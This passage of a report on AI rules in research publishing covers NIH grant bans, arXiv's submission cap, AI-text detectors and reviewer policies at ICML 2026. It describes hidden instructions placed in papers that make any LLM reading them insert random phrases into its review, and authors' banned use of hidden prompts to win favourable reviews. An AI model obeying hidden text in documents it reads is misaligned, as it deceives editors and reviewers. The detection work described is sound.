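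The agency's records cannot show whether AI substantially developed an application, because only the applicants know what the AI did. Even an official who had that information would have to decide how much help is "substantial", and the notice gives no measure. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* makes this harder by allowing AI "in limited aspects to reduce administrative burden". Suppose an investigator writes the scientific plan herself but has a chatbot draft the description of her laboratory's equipment. The advice appears to allow this as administrative work, but the notice forbids it because AI substantially developed that section.

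The notice is also loosely worded about what happens after an award. It says that "if the detection of AI is identified post award", the agency may refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity, disallow costs, suspend the grant or end it. This wording omits "substantially", so a nervous applicant could read it as a threat against any AI use. The notice doesn't explain how the agency would detect AI.

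UCSF has turned NIH's AI ban into an attestation. Before the university submits an application, the principal investigator must certify that it is "my own original ideas and is not substantially developed by AI", and that no section was substantially developed by AI. An administrator can check in seconds that the investigator has certified this. As with a null disclosure, an investigator who conceals substantial AI use has to make a false statement, here to her employer.

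But the certificate repeats the agency's wording and with it the agency's problem. An investigator who thinks "substantially" means more than half can sign honestly after a chatbot has written a third of the text. The university's own guidance page adds to the confusion by saying that the agency won't accept applications "substantially generated" by AI, which sounds narrower than "developed". And the principal investigator signs alone, though colleagues may have written some of the sections. A certificate about specific acts would be easier to test:

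> I have asked everyone who wrote part of this application about their use of AI. No AI tool produced the first draft of the aims or the research plan. The attached list names every section that an AI tool drafted.

An investigator could still lie, but she could no longer claim to have misunderstood the wording. If the university obtained her drafts and chat records, it could tell whether her statement was true.

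### arXiv's two papers a month

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has also limited each submitter, in every field, to two new papers per calendar month and three submissions in progress at once. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) announced the cap as a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation and works out good practice with AI. She argued that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators could restrict the few people far above it, but AI has removed that limit. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions produced almost 9,000 support tickets.

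The earlier restrictions were up to individual moderators, according to Gault (2026) in 404 Media. A fixed limit is easier to defend because moderators don't have to tell authors that their papers are thin. But arXiv's complaint is about quality. It describes narrow papers, "salami papers" that split one study into several, and a marked increase in dense AI-written papers.

A rejected paper also uses up one of the two places because moderators have to read it either way, as 闻乐 (2026) explains in a Chinese report. This fits the cap's purpose of rationing their time.

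In October, the first month under the cap, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4 per cent more than in September. Submissions had doubled over the previous two years, or grown about 3 per cent a month, so there was no sign of a slowdown. One month is too little to judge the cap, and the total might have been higher without it. But if arXiv applied the cap to everyone, at least 21,000 different people submitted papers that month, so growth on that scale no longer depends on a few people submitting large numbers of papers.

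The cap is also easy to avoid because it applies to the person who uploads a paper, not to all its authors, as the astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out. A group of ten can post 20 papers a month by taking turns. Victor Galitski of the University of Maryland made the same point in the *Nature* report that 澎湃新闻 summarised. arXiv could prevent this by counting every author, but then a professor who co-wrote a paper with each of five students in the same month could post only two of them that month.

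### Who loses under a limit that ignores quality

A researcher who works alone has no co-authors to take turns submitting with. If she finishes three papers from one project, the third has to wait until the next month, and a paper that moderators decline still uses up half her monthly allowance. New researchers can't always submit for a colleague, because since January arXiv has required first-time authors to get an endorsement from an established author. Someone who produces two worthless papers a month, or 24 a year, can still submit them all.

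The cap does little harm to most people. Siddhesh Zādéy of Columbia University told *Nature* that two preprints a month is already a lot of work and that the cap won't hold back research. Having no cap also hurts careful authors. Dietterich told Gault that a fairly small proportion of authors send in many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, which can delay good papers by days or weeks. Sigurðsson admitted that the cap also slows some good papers, and nearly 4,000 manuscripts were waiting in October.

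The period a limit covers matters as well as the number of papers it allows. SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, allows one paper a week, so an author can post about four a month but not several on one day. Philip Cohen, who runs it, accepts that people sometimes have good reason to upload three papers at once, but says that a quick series usually points to AI-made work. His rule targets that pattern, but it also makes an honest author with three papers wait two weeks to post them all.

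The NIH cap affects fewer people, but more severely. Only 1.3 per cent of applicants submitted more than six applications in 2024. A scientist who has reached the limit must wait for the next year's rounds, which may be too late for a laboratory whose grant is running out. Resubmissions count too, so someone who revises and resubmits three failed proposals reaches the limit of six with only three ideas.

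Limits on a type of paper can affect fields much less evenly. In late 2025 arXiv's computer science section stopped taking review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review, because so many were low-effort LLM products. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Antoniak, 2026) tested that reasoning with two detection methods. AI-written text was more common among reviews, but almost six times as many AI-written papers were outside that category, where the rule didn't apply. The section on computers and society also stood to lose up to half of its papers, because researchers there write many reviews and position papers for ordinary scholarly reasons.

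One advantage of a cap over a ban is that nobody has to be accused of anything. Delaying a good paper by a month annoys its author, but wrongly banning that author for a year may damage a career. That is why a ban needs a section chair and an appeal, while arXiv can enforce a cap with an automatic count. arXiv could also reduce the harm from the cap by giving a place back whenever a paper passes moderation, so that only authors of declined papers would run out. But moderators would then have more papers to read from prolific authors, and people who split one study into several papers would get a place back for each one that met the minimum standard.

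## Software that detects AI-written text

Most papers that an AI system wrote or rewrote contain no evidence as plain as a nonexistent reference, so some editors and conference organisers use software that estimates whether AI wrote the text. Its results are harder to defend. A plagiarism checker shows the copied passage, but a detector usually returns only a label and a probability, so an editor has nothing to check the result against, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out.

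### How detectors reach a verdict

Many detectors, including the commercial products Pangram and Originality.ai, are classifiers trained to separate human from AI text using large sets of texts whose origin is known. Pangram's developers also train it repeatedly on human texts that are easy to mistake for AI, to reduce false positives. According to the research group Epoch AI, a third detector, GPTZero, relies on perplexity, which is how surprising the word choices are, and burstiness, which is how much that surprise varies across a text. AI systems tend to choose predictable words, so a low score suggests AI, but people who write plain, formulaic prose can get low scores too.

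NeurIPS (2026), which used Pangram this year, explains that the software splits a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each contains AI text. It flags any window with a probability above 0.75, and the paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged. A paper that scores 100 per cent may still contain many sentences written by people, because AI may have written only part of a flagged window.

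Other methods estimate AI use across a large collection of papers rather than judging single ones, by comparing how often certain words appear before and after ChatGPT's release. The news article *Scientists increasingly using AI* reports an early count by Stanford researchers, in which two of the words that chatbots favour had become about 120 and 160 per cent more frequent than in 2021 and 2022. According to the blog post *New Study* (2025), a later study by Liang and colleagues of more than a million papers and preprints found signs of AI input in up to 22 per cent of computer science papers. He and Bu's estimate for journals with and without AI policies also used this kind of method.

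Such an estimate can't establish whether any one paper contains AI-written text. Suppose a word appeared in 4 of every 100 abstracts before ChatGPT and appears in 10 of every 100 now. If human habits haven't changed, AI probably accounts for six of the ten. The other four abstracts would have contained the word anyway, and nobody can tell from the count which four they are. Counting hundreds of other words as well makes the total more accurate but still doesn't identify the papers.

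### The cancer journals' study

The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) has tested a detector on text submitted to ten of its journals from 2021 to 2024. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale analysed 46,500 abstracts, 46,021 methods sections and 29,544 sets of reviewer comments. They chose abstracts because they expected authors to use AI there most, and methods sections because they had seen detectors make mistakes on them. They don't name the detector in their published summary, but notes on Evanko's talk in Science Integrity Digest's *Peer Review Congress Chicago* (2025) identify it as Pangram.

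The researchers tested for false positives on manuscripts written before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Almost nobody could have used a chatbot to write a paper before then, so nearly every flag on those texts is a mistake.

| Text | Flagged, 2021 to September 2022 (false positives) | Flagged, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.22% (40 of 18,467) | 23% (2,749 of 11,959) |
| Methods sections | 0.07% (13 of 18,303) | 10% (1,209 of 11,875) |
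| Reviewer comments | 0.03% (4 of 12,908) | 4.8% (348 of 7,211) |

If the detector's error rate on abstracts was the same in 2024, only about 26 of that year's 2,749 flags were wrong. Human writing may have changed since 2022 as people read more AI text and picked up its style, but it would have had to change a great deal to explain a rise in the share of abstracts flagged from 0.22 to 23 per cent. The share flagged ranged from 12 per cent at one journal to 33 per cent at another.

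Accounts differ on how many authors disclosed their AI use. According to the notes on the talk, fewer than 25 per cent of the authors whose text the detector flagged had disclosed it. The Scholarly Kitchen's *How the AI Debate Has Changed in Just a Few Short Years* (2025) reports that "fewer than 25% of authors disclosed using AI", which sounds like a share of all authors. The notes are more plausible. If nearly a quarter of all authors had disclosed AI use, about as many would have disclosed it as were flagged, and Evanko would have had little reason to call disclosure unreliable. A quarter of the 23 per cent flagged in 2024 is just under 6 per cent of manuscripts, so these journals' disclosure rate may have been close to the highest rate at the JAMA Network.

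In late 2023 the AACR journals banned reviewers from using generative AI, and the number of reviews flagged fell from 46 to 34 in the last quarter of that year. Evanko and Di Natale describe a drop of more than 50 per cent, but the fall from 46 to 34 is 26 per cent. A drop that small could easily be chance, though the ban may have had a larger effect than the counts suggest, because flags had been rising until then. Any effect was brief, since the 348 reviews flagged in 2024 average 87 a quarter, nearly twice the number before the ban.

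The journals rejected manuscripts with flagged text before peer review substantially more often than other manuscripts, regardless of where the authors worked. The Scholarly Kitchen takes this as evidence of bias against "stated AI usage", but most authors whose text was flagged had not stated any. Evanko said in his talk that the link was confounded with lower quality, so editors may have been rejecting weaker papers whose authors also used AI. Flagged reviews received slightly lower ratings. Peer Review Congress lists only an abstract for the study, with no full article in which readers could examine either link.

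### Other tests of accuracy

Researchers with no stake in the detectors have reached similar results for the best ones. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a research brief from an institute at the University of Chicago, summarises a test by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of three commercial detectors and the open-source RoBERTa. Pangram's error rates were close to zero, while RoBERTa wrongly flagged up to 78 per cent of human texts. Originality.ai and GPTZero wrongly flagged at most 1 per cent of longer human texts, according to The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near-perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals*. Chicago Booth reports that all three commercial tools were less accurate on passages under 50 words, so an editor shouldn't rely on a verdict about a single sentence or a figure caption. The test included product reviews, news, novels, blogs and CVs,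 but no scientific papers.

Epoch AI included scientific writing when it tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. Its human sample was 495 passages of about 500 words, all written before 2022, a third by scientists. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction and one was scientific. All three detectors caught nearly all the AI text written from a simple request, but they missed more in a harder test, especially in scientific writing. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote a paper.

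Finding no false positives among 165 scientific passages is a good result, but a sample of that size rules out only error rates above about 1.8 per cent. The AACR's 18,467 old abstracts are a much better guide to how rarely Pangram makes this mistake.

These results weaken the broadest objection to detectors. *From the Turing Test to AI detectors* (Doğan and Doğan, 2026), a letter to an anaesthesiology journal, cites evidence that some detectors do barely better than chance, and argues that software which measures surface style can't judge meaning. The evidence about accuracy still applies to many free tools, but not to the best commercial ones. None of these tools can judge meaning, and this matters most when a person wrote a text and AI edited it.

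### Writers whose first language is not English

In the best-known criticism of detectors, Liang and colleagues found in 2023 that the detectors they tested labelled more than half of a set of English-exam essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. According to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), the misclassified essays had low perplexity, so the tools may have been penalising a limited vocabulary. Turnitin, which sells a detector, replied that its tool made significantly more mistakes on non-native writing only in texts shorter than its 300-word minimum.

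Newer tests show that results depend heavily on the detector. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an English editing company between 2018 and 2022. Six detectors wrongly flagged between 88 and 100 per cent of the manuscripts, three flagged 17 to 25 per cent, and four flagged fewer than 1 per cent. All the manuscripts were written by people, so the test can't show whether the last four can detect AI-written text or just rarely flag anything. One of the researchers works for the editing company, which supplied the data.

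Park and colleagues also compared each manuscript with the version that a native-speaking editor had corrected. Although the editors followed rules that banned AI rewriting, their corrections raised the false positive rate of one detector, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25 to 32 per cent and lowered that of another, MAGE, from 17 to 8 per cent. Another set of results in the paper shows changes in the same directions but of somewhat different sizes. Paying for human editing could therefore make a manuscript more or less likely to be wrongly flagged as AI-written, depending on which tool a journal uses. The study has no manuscripts by native speakers, so it can't measure bias against non-native writers directly.

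Error rates measured on one kind of writing also don't apply to another. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) reports a test on essays by German and Spanish learners of English. The detector Binoculars was right 68 per cent of the time, and DivEye, the researchers' own detector, was right 82 per cent of the time. Both were among the four detectors that hardly ever flagged the manuscripts in the later study. Different settings probably explain part of this, and research papers are also unlike learners' essays.

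The AACR's figures are the most useful evidence on possible bias in Pangram. Even if all 40 of Pangram's mistakes on old abstracts fell on authors from countries where English is not the main language, and those authors wrote only half of the manuscripts, the error rate for them would be 0.43 per cent. Bias of that size can't explain why authors in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to have their text flagged after ChatGPT's release. The likelier reason is that the others use AI more, often for help with English. According to Bradford, He and Bu found a similar pattern in published papers and suggested that AI may be lowering translation barriers.

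An accurate detector will therefore still flag these authors more often, and much of what it flags may be language help that journals allow.

### How often a flag is right

The chance that a flagged manuscript contains AI text depends on the detector's error rates and on the base rate, which is the share of submissions that contain AI text. Suppose a journal receives 10,000 manuscripts, and its detector flags 90 per cent of those that contain AI text and 1 per cent of those that do not.

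| | AI text in 20% of manuscripts | AI text in 1% of manuscripts |
|---|---|---|
| Contain AI text | 2,000 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 1,800 | 90 |
| Contain no AI text | 8,000 | 9,900 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are right | 1,800 / 1,880 ≈ 96% | 90 / 189 ≈ 48% |

In general, if *p* is the share of manuscripts with AI text, *s* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of the others that it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are right is

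*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The detector raises about the same number of wrong flags in both columns, but far fewer correct ones in the second. With the AACR's false-positive rate of 0.22 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the second column would have about 22 wrong flags, and 80 per cent of its flags would be right.

Few journals are now likely to have a base rate of AI-written text as low as 1 per cent, but some kinds of text will. In 2024, the AACR's abstracts were flagged almost five times as often as its reviews. If the detector made mistakes equally often on both, a flag on a review was more likely to be wrong than a flag on an abstract.

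### What a correct flag shows

Many policies allow some AI writing, so a correct flag does not prove that an author broke the rules. If three quarters of the 2,000 manuscripts with AI text in the first column contain only polishing that the journal permits, the other 500 break the rule. Assuming the detector catches all kinds of AI text equally well, it will flag 450 of those 500. It flags 1,880 manuscripts in total, so 96 per cent of the flagged manuscripts contain AI text, but only 24 per cent break the rule.

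Evanko and Di Natale could not distinguish text that AI had written from text it had translated or edited. Yet AACR's *Abstract Submission Guidelines* (2025) for its meetings depend on that distinction. Authors may use AI, but if it produced "new text or other material", they must disclose this in a sentence in the abstract. If a detector flags an abstract without that sentence, the author could have concealed a chatbot's draft or only used AI to correct her grammar. *CoCoNUTS*, a preprint on AI-written peer reviews quoted in the newsletter Scalene (2025), also found that general-purpose detectors have difficulty separating text that AI polished from text that it substantially generated.

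The NeurIPS conference narrowed this gap by writing a stricter rule for its 2026 position papers, which argue for a point of view. Authors could use AI in the research, but in the paper itself only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes", and they had to declare how they had used it. With Pangram's default windows, 42.7 per cent of the submissions scored 90 per cent or more. The chairs worried that one AI-written passage could cause the software to flag a long stretch of human text. They ran it again on windows of about 100 words, and the share fell to 12.7 per cent. But of ten papers generated by ChatGPT, which had all scored 100 per cent with the longer windows, three scored below 90 per cent with the shorter ones.

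To test Pangram on permitted editing, the chairs took a 100-word passage from each of ten papers published before ChatGPT and had an AI model change it in different ways. Pangram flagged none of the passages after permitted edits such as proofreading and light copyediting, and flagged passages after clearly forbidden uses. This is encouraging, but zero errors in ten passages is compatible with an error rate as high as 26 per cent. A wrong flag on one window would do little harm to a paper with dozens of windows, unless something about the author's style caused wrong flags throughout.

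The chairs rejected 178 of the 969 submissions without the usual right of appeal. Some had detection scores of at least 90 per cent. Others scored at least 80 per cent and had another problem, such as a second rejected paper by one of the authors. The rest scored at least 50 per cent, and their authors had denied using AI or declared nothing. Another 123 submissions, with scores from 80 to 90 per cent, faced rejection unless their authors supplied a version history that marked the text before and after AI edits and showed that AI had added no new substance.

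This second procedure is fairer because it lets authors answer the software with evidence. Rejecting the third group outright is also fairly easy to defend, because the detector's result contradicted what the authors had declared or failed to declare. Rejecting a paper on its score alone is harder to defend, and ICLR chose not to do so with its 2026 submissions. The chairs classed heavy line editing as borderline and admitted that authors who use AI extensively but responsibly often look the same as those who break the rule. Authors with scores near the top of the scale could also have had drafts to show.

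### Uses that a detector can support

The first use is screening. A journal that can't read every manuscript closely can use detector scores to decide which ones an editor should read first, as long as the editor then looks for problems that others can verify, such as a false reference, a claim the data don't support, or a conflict with the authors' disclosure statement.

A score can also justify a question. *Disclosure is not documentation*, an article on recording AI use, cites a comparison of editorial policies whose researchers caution that detectors are unsuitable as the sole basis for editorial or misconduct decisions. Asking costs an honest author little, and the answer may settle the matter. A journal could write the limits into its policy:

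> If the detector flags at least half of a manuscript's text and the AI field reads "No reportable AI use", the editor must send the authors the flagged passages and ask how they wrote them. Authors may answer with drafts, a version history or an explanation. The editor may not reject a manuscript or report its authors based on a detector's score alone.

Two editors using the same software would agree on when to ask for an explanation, because the trigger is a number and a fixed phrase, but they might disagree about whether the explanation is convincing. The policy should also specify the detector, its version and the window size, since at NeurIPS changing the window size alone moved 30 per cent of submissions across the 90 per cent threshold.

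Detectors are most reliable for monitoring how common AI writing is, because an editor can correct the total for known error rates without knowing which flags are wrong. The true share of texts with AI writing is roughly the flagged share minus the false positive rate, divided by the share caught minus the false positive rate. Assuming Pangram caught 90 per cent of the AI text in the AACR's 2024 abstracts, the true share was (0.230 − 0.0022) / (0.90 − 0.0022), or about 25 per cent, compared with the 23 per cent flagged.

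Journals and conferences can use the same figures to see whether a new policy changes anything, as the AACR did with its ban on AI in reviews. *An Analysis of AI-Generated Content* reports that AI text became more common across editions of one workshop, although its spotlight papers were still almost entirely written by people. Comparisons over time need the same version of a detector, and Epoch AI notes that developers can update detectors without notice. A journal should therefore keep its old manuscripts and run them through the current version alongside the new ones.

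## AI rules for peer reviewers

Reviewers often face stricter AI rules than authors do, for two reasons. A reviewer who pastes an unpublished paper into a chatbot risks exposing somebody else's work, whereas an author would be exposing their own. Editors also invite reviewers for their own judgement of the paper, not a chatbot's.

These reasons call for different rules, because one concerns where the paper's text goes and the other what the reviewer asks the model to do. A reviewer who runs a model on her own computer and asks it to list a paper's weaknesses keeps the paper confidential but delegates the judgement. If she pastes a difficult proof into a free chatbot and asks for an explanation, she may breach confidentiality but still judges the paper herself.

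### From a full ban to limited help

NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) bars people who review grant applications from using LLMs to analyse an application or write a critique. NIH explains that nobody can guarantee where an AI tool sends or stores what a reviewer enters. Before a review meeting, reviewers sign an agreement that covers the ban on uploading. They may ask for an exception for accessibility technology, but must tell the official in charge before using it. NIH repeated the ban in May 2026.

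Confidentiality doesn't fully explain the ban, which covers even a model running on the reviewer's own computer. The promise that reviewers sign mentions only "online generative AI tools", so a reviewer who used a local model could break the ban without breaking the promise. The notice doesn't describe any way to detect breaches, so the rule depends largely on reviewers' honesty.

ICMJE's *Use of AI by Reviewers*, part of a section added in January 2026, requires reviewers to follow the journal's policy or ask permission before they use AI. They should also tell the journal about any use and check the output. ICMJE's texts differ on who can approve uploading a manuscript to a tool that may not keep it confidential. The reviewer section lets the journal permit this, but the general principles in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* require the authors' explicit permission. A reviewer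 with only the editor's approval would therefore breach the general principles.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules of leading conferences and journals. Several computer vision conferences still ban LLMs completely. *Nature* and CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, allow help with language only. CHI's reviewers may not share any of the paper with an LLM, whereas *Nature*'s may if the tool is secure and not public. NeurIPS 2025 let reviewers ask an LLM to explain concepts, and ACL Rolling Review allows tools that help check proofs. ICLR 2026 banned no particular use but required reviewers to disclose every use, even cosmetic ones.

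Even specialists read these rules differently. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) count ICLR 2026 and ACL Rolling Review among the venues that let reviewers use LLMs only to polish their reviews.

Saha and colleagues also tested whether software could enforce a polishing-only rule. They collected 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier, then had LLMs polish them or write new reviews of the same papers. Pangram caught 98.3 per cent of the reviews that an LLM had written without a reviewer's input, and flagged none of the original human ones. But it classed 3.1 per cent of the polished reviews as AI-written, and GPTZero misclassed 3.4 per cent. NeurIPS 2025 had more than 75,000 reviews. If LLMs had polished 30,000 of them, Pangram would have flagged about 930 reviews that followed the rule, so a conference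 couldn't safely punish reviewers on that evidence.

### Two policies at ICML 2026

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) banned reviewers from using LLMs in 2025. Before writing the 2026 rules, its organisers asked past reviewers what they wanted. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 40 per cent of the 74 respondents to the second of two surveys strongly preferred a ban, and about 30 per cent strongly preferred limited use. A sample this small gives only a rough estimate, but the organisers concluded that any single rule would alienate many reviewers, so they wrote two.

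Policy A prohibited LLMs at every stage of reviewing. It excused only inadvertent use through tools such as search engines and spell checkers. Policy B let reviewers use an LLM to understand the paper and related work and to polish their reviews. They could give it the submission if the tool didn't train on their data and limited how long it kept that data. They could not ask it to assess the paper, suggest points or questions for the review, or write an outline or a full draft.

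Some of Policy B's distinctions were very fine. For example, reviewers could ask AI clarifying questions about a submission but could not ask it for a summary. ICML's organisers admitted in advance that they could not realistically enforce parts of the policy, such as the condition on privacy.

Authors and reviewers both had a say in which policy applied. Authors required Policy A for 7,041 of the 23,918 main-track papers (29.4 per cent) and allowed either policy for the rest. Those who required A also had to be willing to review under it. Among the 16,824 reviewers whom ICML asked, 16.2 per cent preferred A, 33.9 per cent preferred B and 49.9 per cent accepted either. ICML gave each reviewer one policy for all their papers and put nobody who strongly preferred B under A. Another 486 reviewers, whom area chairs recruited during the reviewing period, had to follow A.

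ICML displayed each reviewer's assigned policy on their personal page and put a reminder on every paper they received. In the review form, reviewers had to affirm that they had followed the policy and understood that a breach could lead to the rejection of their own submissions.

### Two phrases out of 170,000

To find breaches of Policy A, ICML used a method from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) instead of ordinary AI-text detectors. The organisers hid an instruction in each paper's file for any LLM that read it to include two phrases in its review, drawn at random for each paper from a dictionary of 170,000 phrases. If a review contained both, a person read it to rule out innocent explanations, such as a reviewer who had noticed the hidden text and mentioned it.

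The random draw protects honest reviewers, including those who naturally write like a chatbot. Rao and colleagues explain that the organisers draw the phrases independently of anything reviewers write, so the chance that an honest review contains them can be kept low.

The dictionary also has to be large because a conference tests so many reviews. In one of Rao and colleagues' designs, the hidden text specified the review's opening words, chosen from 1,200 possible combinations. An honest reviewer would match the chosen opening at most once in 1,200 times. Across the roughly 53,000 reviews that ICML received under Policy A, that rate could have produced as many as 44 wrong accusations.

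A dictionary of 170,000 phrases contains about 14.4 billion possible pairs (170,000 × 169,999 / 2), so the chance of drawing any given pair is below one in ten billion. An honest review will contain some dictionary phrases anyway. If it contains eight, they form 28 pairs (8 × 7 / 2), and the chance that one of them matches the drawn pair is 28 in 14.4 billion, or about one in 500 million. Across 53,000 such reviews, the expected number of chance matches is about 0.0001.

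The organisers published the same figure, 0.0001, as the probability of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review. Statisticians call this the family-wise error rate because it covers the whole set of tests. Eight phrases is only an illustrative assumption, but it shows how one in ten billion for a pair and one in 10,000 for the conference can both be right. By comparison, at its error rate on the cancer journals' old reviews, Pangram would have wrongly flagged about 16 of ICML's 53,000 reviews.

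### 795 reviews, 506 reviewers and 497 papers

ICML announced the results in March 2026, while reviewing was still under way. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the test found 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had broken Policy A. It puts this at about 1 per cent of all reviews, including those under Policy B. The share of Policy A reviews was about 1.5 per cent.

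ICML deleted all 795 reviews. It also removed 51 reviewers from the conference, about a tenth of those it had caught, because the test had flagged more than half of their reviews. It deleted all the reviews these 51 had written, including those the test had not flagged.

The 497 papers were rejected under ICML's reciprocal reviewing rule, which required each submission to nominate one of its authors as a reviewer and rejected the submission if that reviewer broke Policy A. Of the 506 reviewers who broke the policy, 398 were reciprocal reviewers. Because some of them had been nominated on more than one paper, their breaches led to 497 rejections, about 2 per cent of all submissions. The other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission, so their breaches led to no rejections.

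In the first version of the announcement, Agarwal and colleagues wrote that the 497 papers belonged to "506 reciprocal reviewers". On 26 March they corrected the number of reviewers to 398 and added the 0.0001 error rate. The number of rejected papers did not change, but readers of the original would have thought that every flagged reviewer had lost a paper.

A flag showed that an LLM had read the paper and that some of its output had reached the review, but not that the LLM had written the whole review. Agarwal and colleagues said they were judging only whether the reviewers had used an LLM after agreeing not to, not the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

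Because Policy A banned all LLM use, ICML did not have to decide how much LLM help to allow. Nearly all the reviewers assigned to Policy A had chosen it or said they would accept it, so few could complain that ICML had forced an unworkable rule on them. They also knew the penalty, and anyone who doubted a flag could look up how rarely the test was wrong. Some reviewers wrote to the organisers to admit breaking the rule and accept responsibility.

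Enforcement depended heavily on the simple ban, as Policy B shows. Kim and colleagues report that the same test flagged nearly 1,000 of the roughly 34,000 reviews under Policy B (about 2.9 per cent), and that ICML took no action. Policy B allowed reviewers to give the paper to an LLM and have it polish their text. Some of the flagged reviews were probably written entirely by a chatbot, which Policy B prohibited, but the phrases alone could not distinguish them from reviews that used an LLM in permitted ways.

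### How much AI use went unpunished

The test can miss cases, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledged that it may have caught only the most careless copying. Kim and colleagues surveyed ICML's reviewers anonymously in July, excluding those the conference had caught. Of the 732 respondents who said they had reviewed under Policy A, 22.5 per cent admitted using an LLM, whereas ICML had caught 506 of about 11,000 Policy A reviewers, or fewer than 5 per cent. Respondents were volunteers, and highly rated reviewers were overrepresented, but adjusting for that barely changed the result.

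Reviewers broke Policy B even more often. Of 425 respondents, 36.5 per cent reported at least one use that it explicitly banned, such as having an LLM draft part of the review or identify a paper's strengths and weaknesses. About 41 per cent had asked an LLM to check whether a paper was technically correct, which the policy neither explicitly allowed nor banned. Those who admitted inappropriate or doubtful use often blamed their workload or said they didn't know what was allowed. Clearer examples could help with the confusion, but not the workload.

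In *Both sides of LLM peer review at ICML 2026*, Liu (2026) describes choosing Policy B as a reviewer, following it and winning a Gold Reviewer award. As an author that same year, Liu received a review that looked machine-written.

Other estimates of AI use in reviews vary widely, partly because researchers count different things:

| Reviews | What researchers counted | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
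| Four AI conferences, 2023–2024 | Review text that AI had substantially changed | 6.5–16.9% of text | Saha and colleagues |
| ICLR 2024 | Reviews with at least some AI help | At least 15.8% | Rao and colleagues |
| Ten cancer journals, 2024 | Sets of comments that a detector flagged | 4.8% | Evanko and Di Natale |
| ICLR 2026 | Reviews that Pangram's makers classed as fully AI-generated | 21% | Saha and colleagues |
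| ICML 2026, papers under Policy A | Sampled reviews that Pangram classed as AI-written or mixed | 47.8% | Kim and colleagues |
| ICML 2026, papers open to Policy B | Sampled reviews that Pangram classed as AI-written or mixed | 63.0% | Kim and colleagues |
| ICML 2026, survey | Reviewers who said they had used an LLM | 50.5% | Kim and colleagues |

Saha and colleagues warn that the 21 per cent for ICLR probably includes reviews that people and AI wrote together. Polishing alone can't explain much of it, since a detector that misclassified 3.1 per cent of polished reviews would account for only about three of the 21 points even if every reviewer had polished their text. Reviewers who wrote a few criticisms and had an LLM expand them could account for more. Saha and colleagues treat that as a breach of a polishing-only rule, though a less serious one than having a chatbot judge the paper.

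The real rate of breaches under Policy A is therefore uncertain, but the survey and the Pangram sample both suggest it is far above the 1.5 per cent of reviews in which ICML could prove a breach.

### Objections to the hidden text and the rejected papers

NeurIPS also put hidden instructions in papers in 2026, and some reviewers objected. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, wrote that "a trap that presumes bad faith" damages the relationship that reviewing depends on, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair, pointed to the hundreds of reviewers the method had caught.

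Shah's reply shows that the method works, but it doesn't address Auer's worry about trust, which nobody appears to have measured. A better reply is that ICML did not keep its intentions secret. In December 2025 Agarwal and colleagues told reviewers to expect automated tools that help detect LLM use, and the hidden text was public knowledge for almost the whole review period.

ICML's use of hidden phrases looks like a double standard, because its *Peer-review Ethics* forbids authors to hide instructions to LLMs in their papers. ICML may reject all of an author's submissions for doing so. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), ICML called it misconduct for authors to seek a favourable review this way, even though reviewers were not supposed to use LLMs. It compared this to offering a bribe, which is wrong even if the reviewer must refuse it. ICML considered hidden text acceptable if it only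 detects LLM use. The distinction is reasonable, because ICML's phrases did not tell the LLM what to think of the paper.

Ben Recht, a machine-learning researcher, called the whole exercise a farce in *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* (2026), an essay reposted by Theory of Computing Report. He objected that the policies rested on a survey with 74 replies and that organisers were treating everyone as a cheat. He got some facts wrong. He wrote of rejecting 800 papers, but that is roughly the number of flagged reviews. He also said that ICML had rejected every paper a flagged reviewer had co-written. ICML rejected only the papers for which that person was the nominated reviewer, although its ethics rules would have allowed it to go further. He makes a stronger, more general argument that adding rules makes reviewing more mechanical, and that mechanical work is what people hand to LLMs.

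The penalty also fell on co-authors who had broken no rule. The argument for it is that a paper receives reviews in return for its nominated author's work, so if the nominee doesn't do that work, the paper has not met the conditions of submission. Penalizing the paper also gives co-authors a reason to nominate someone conscientious.

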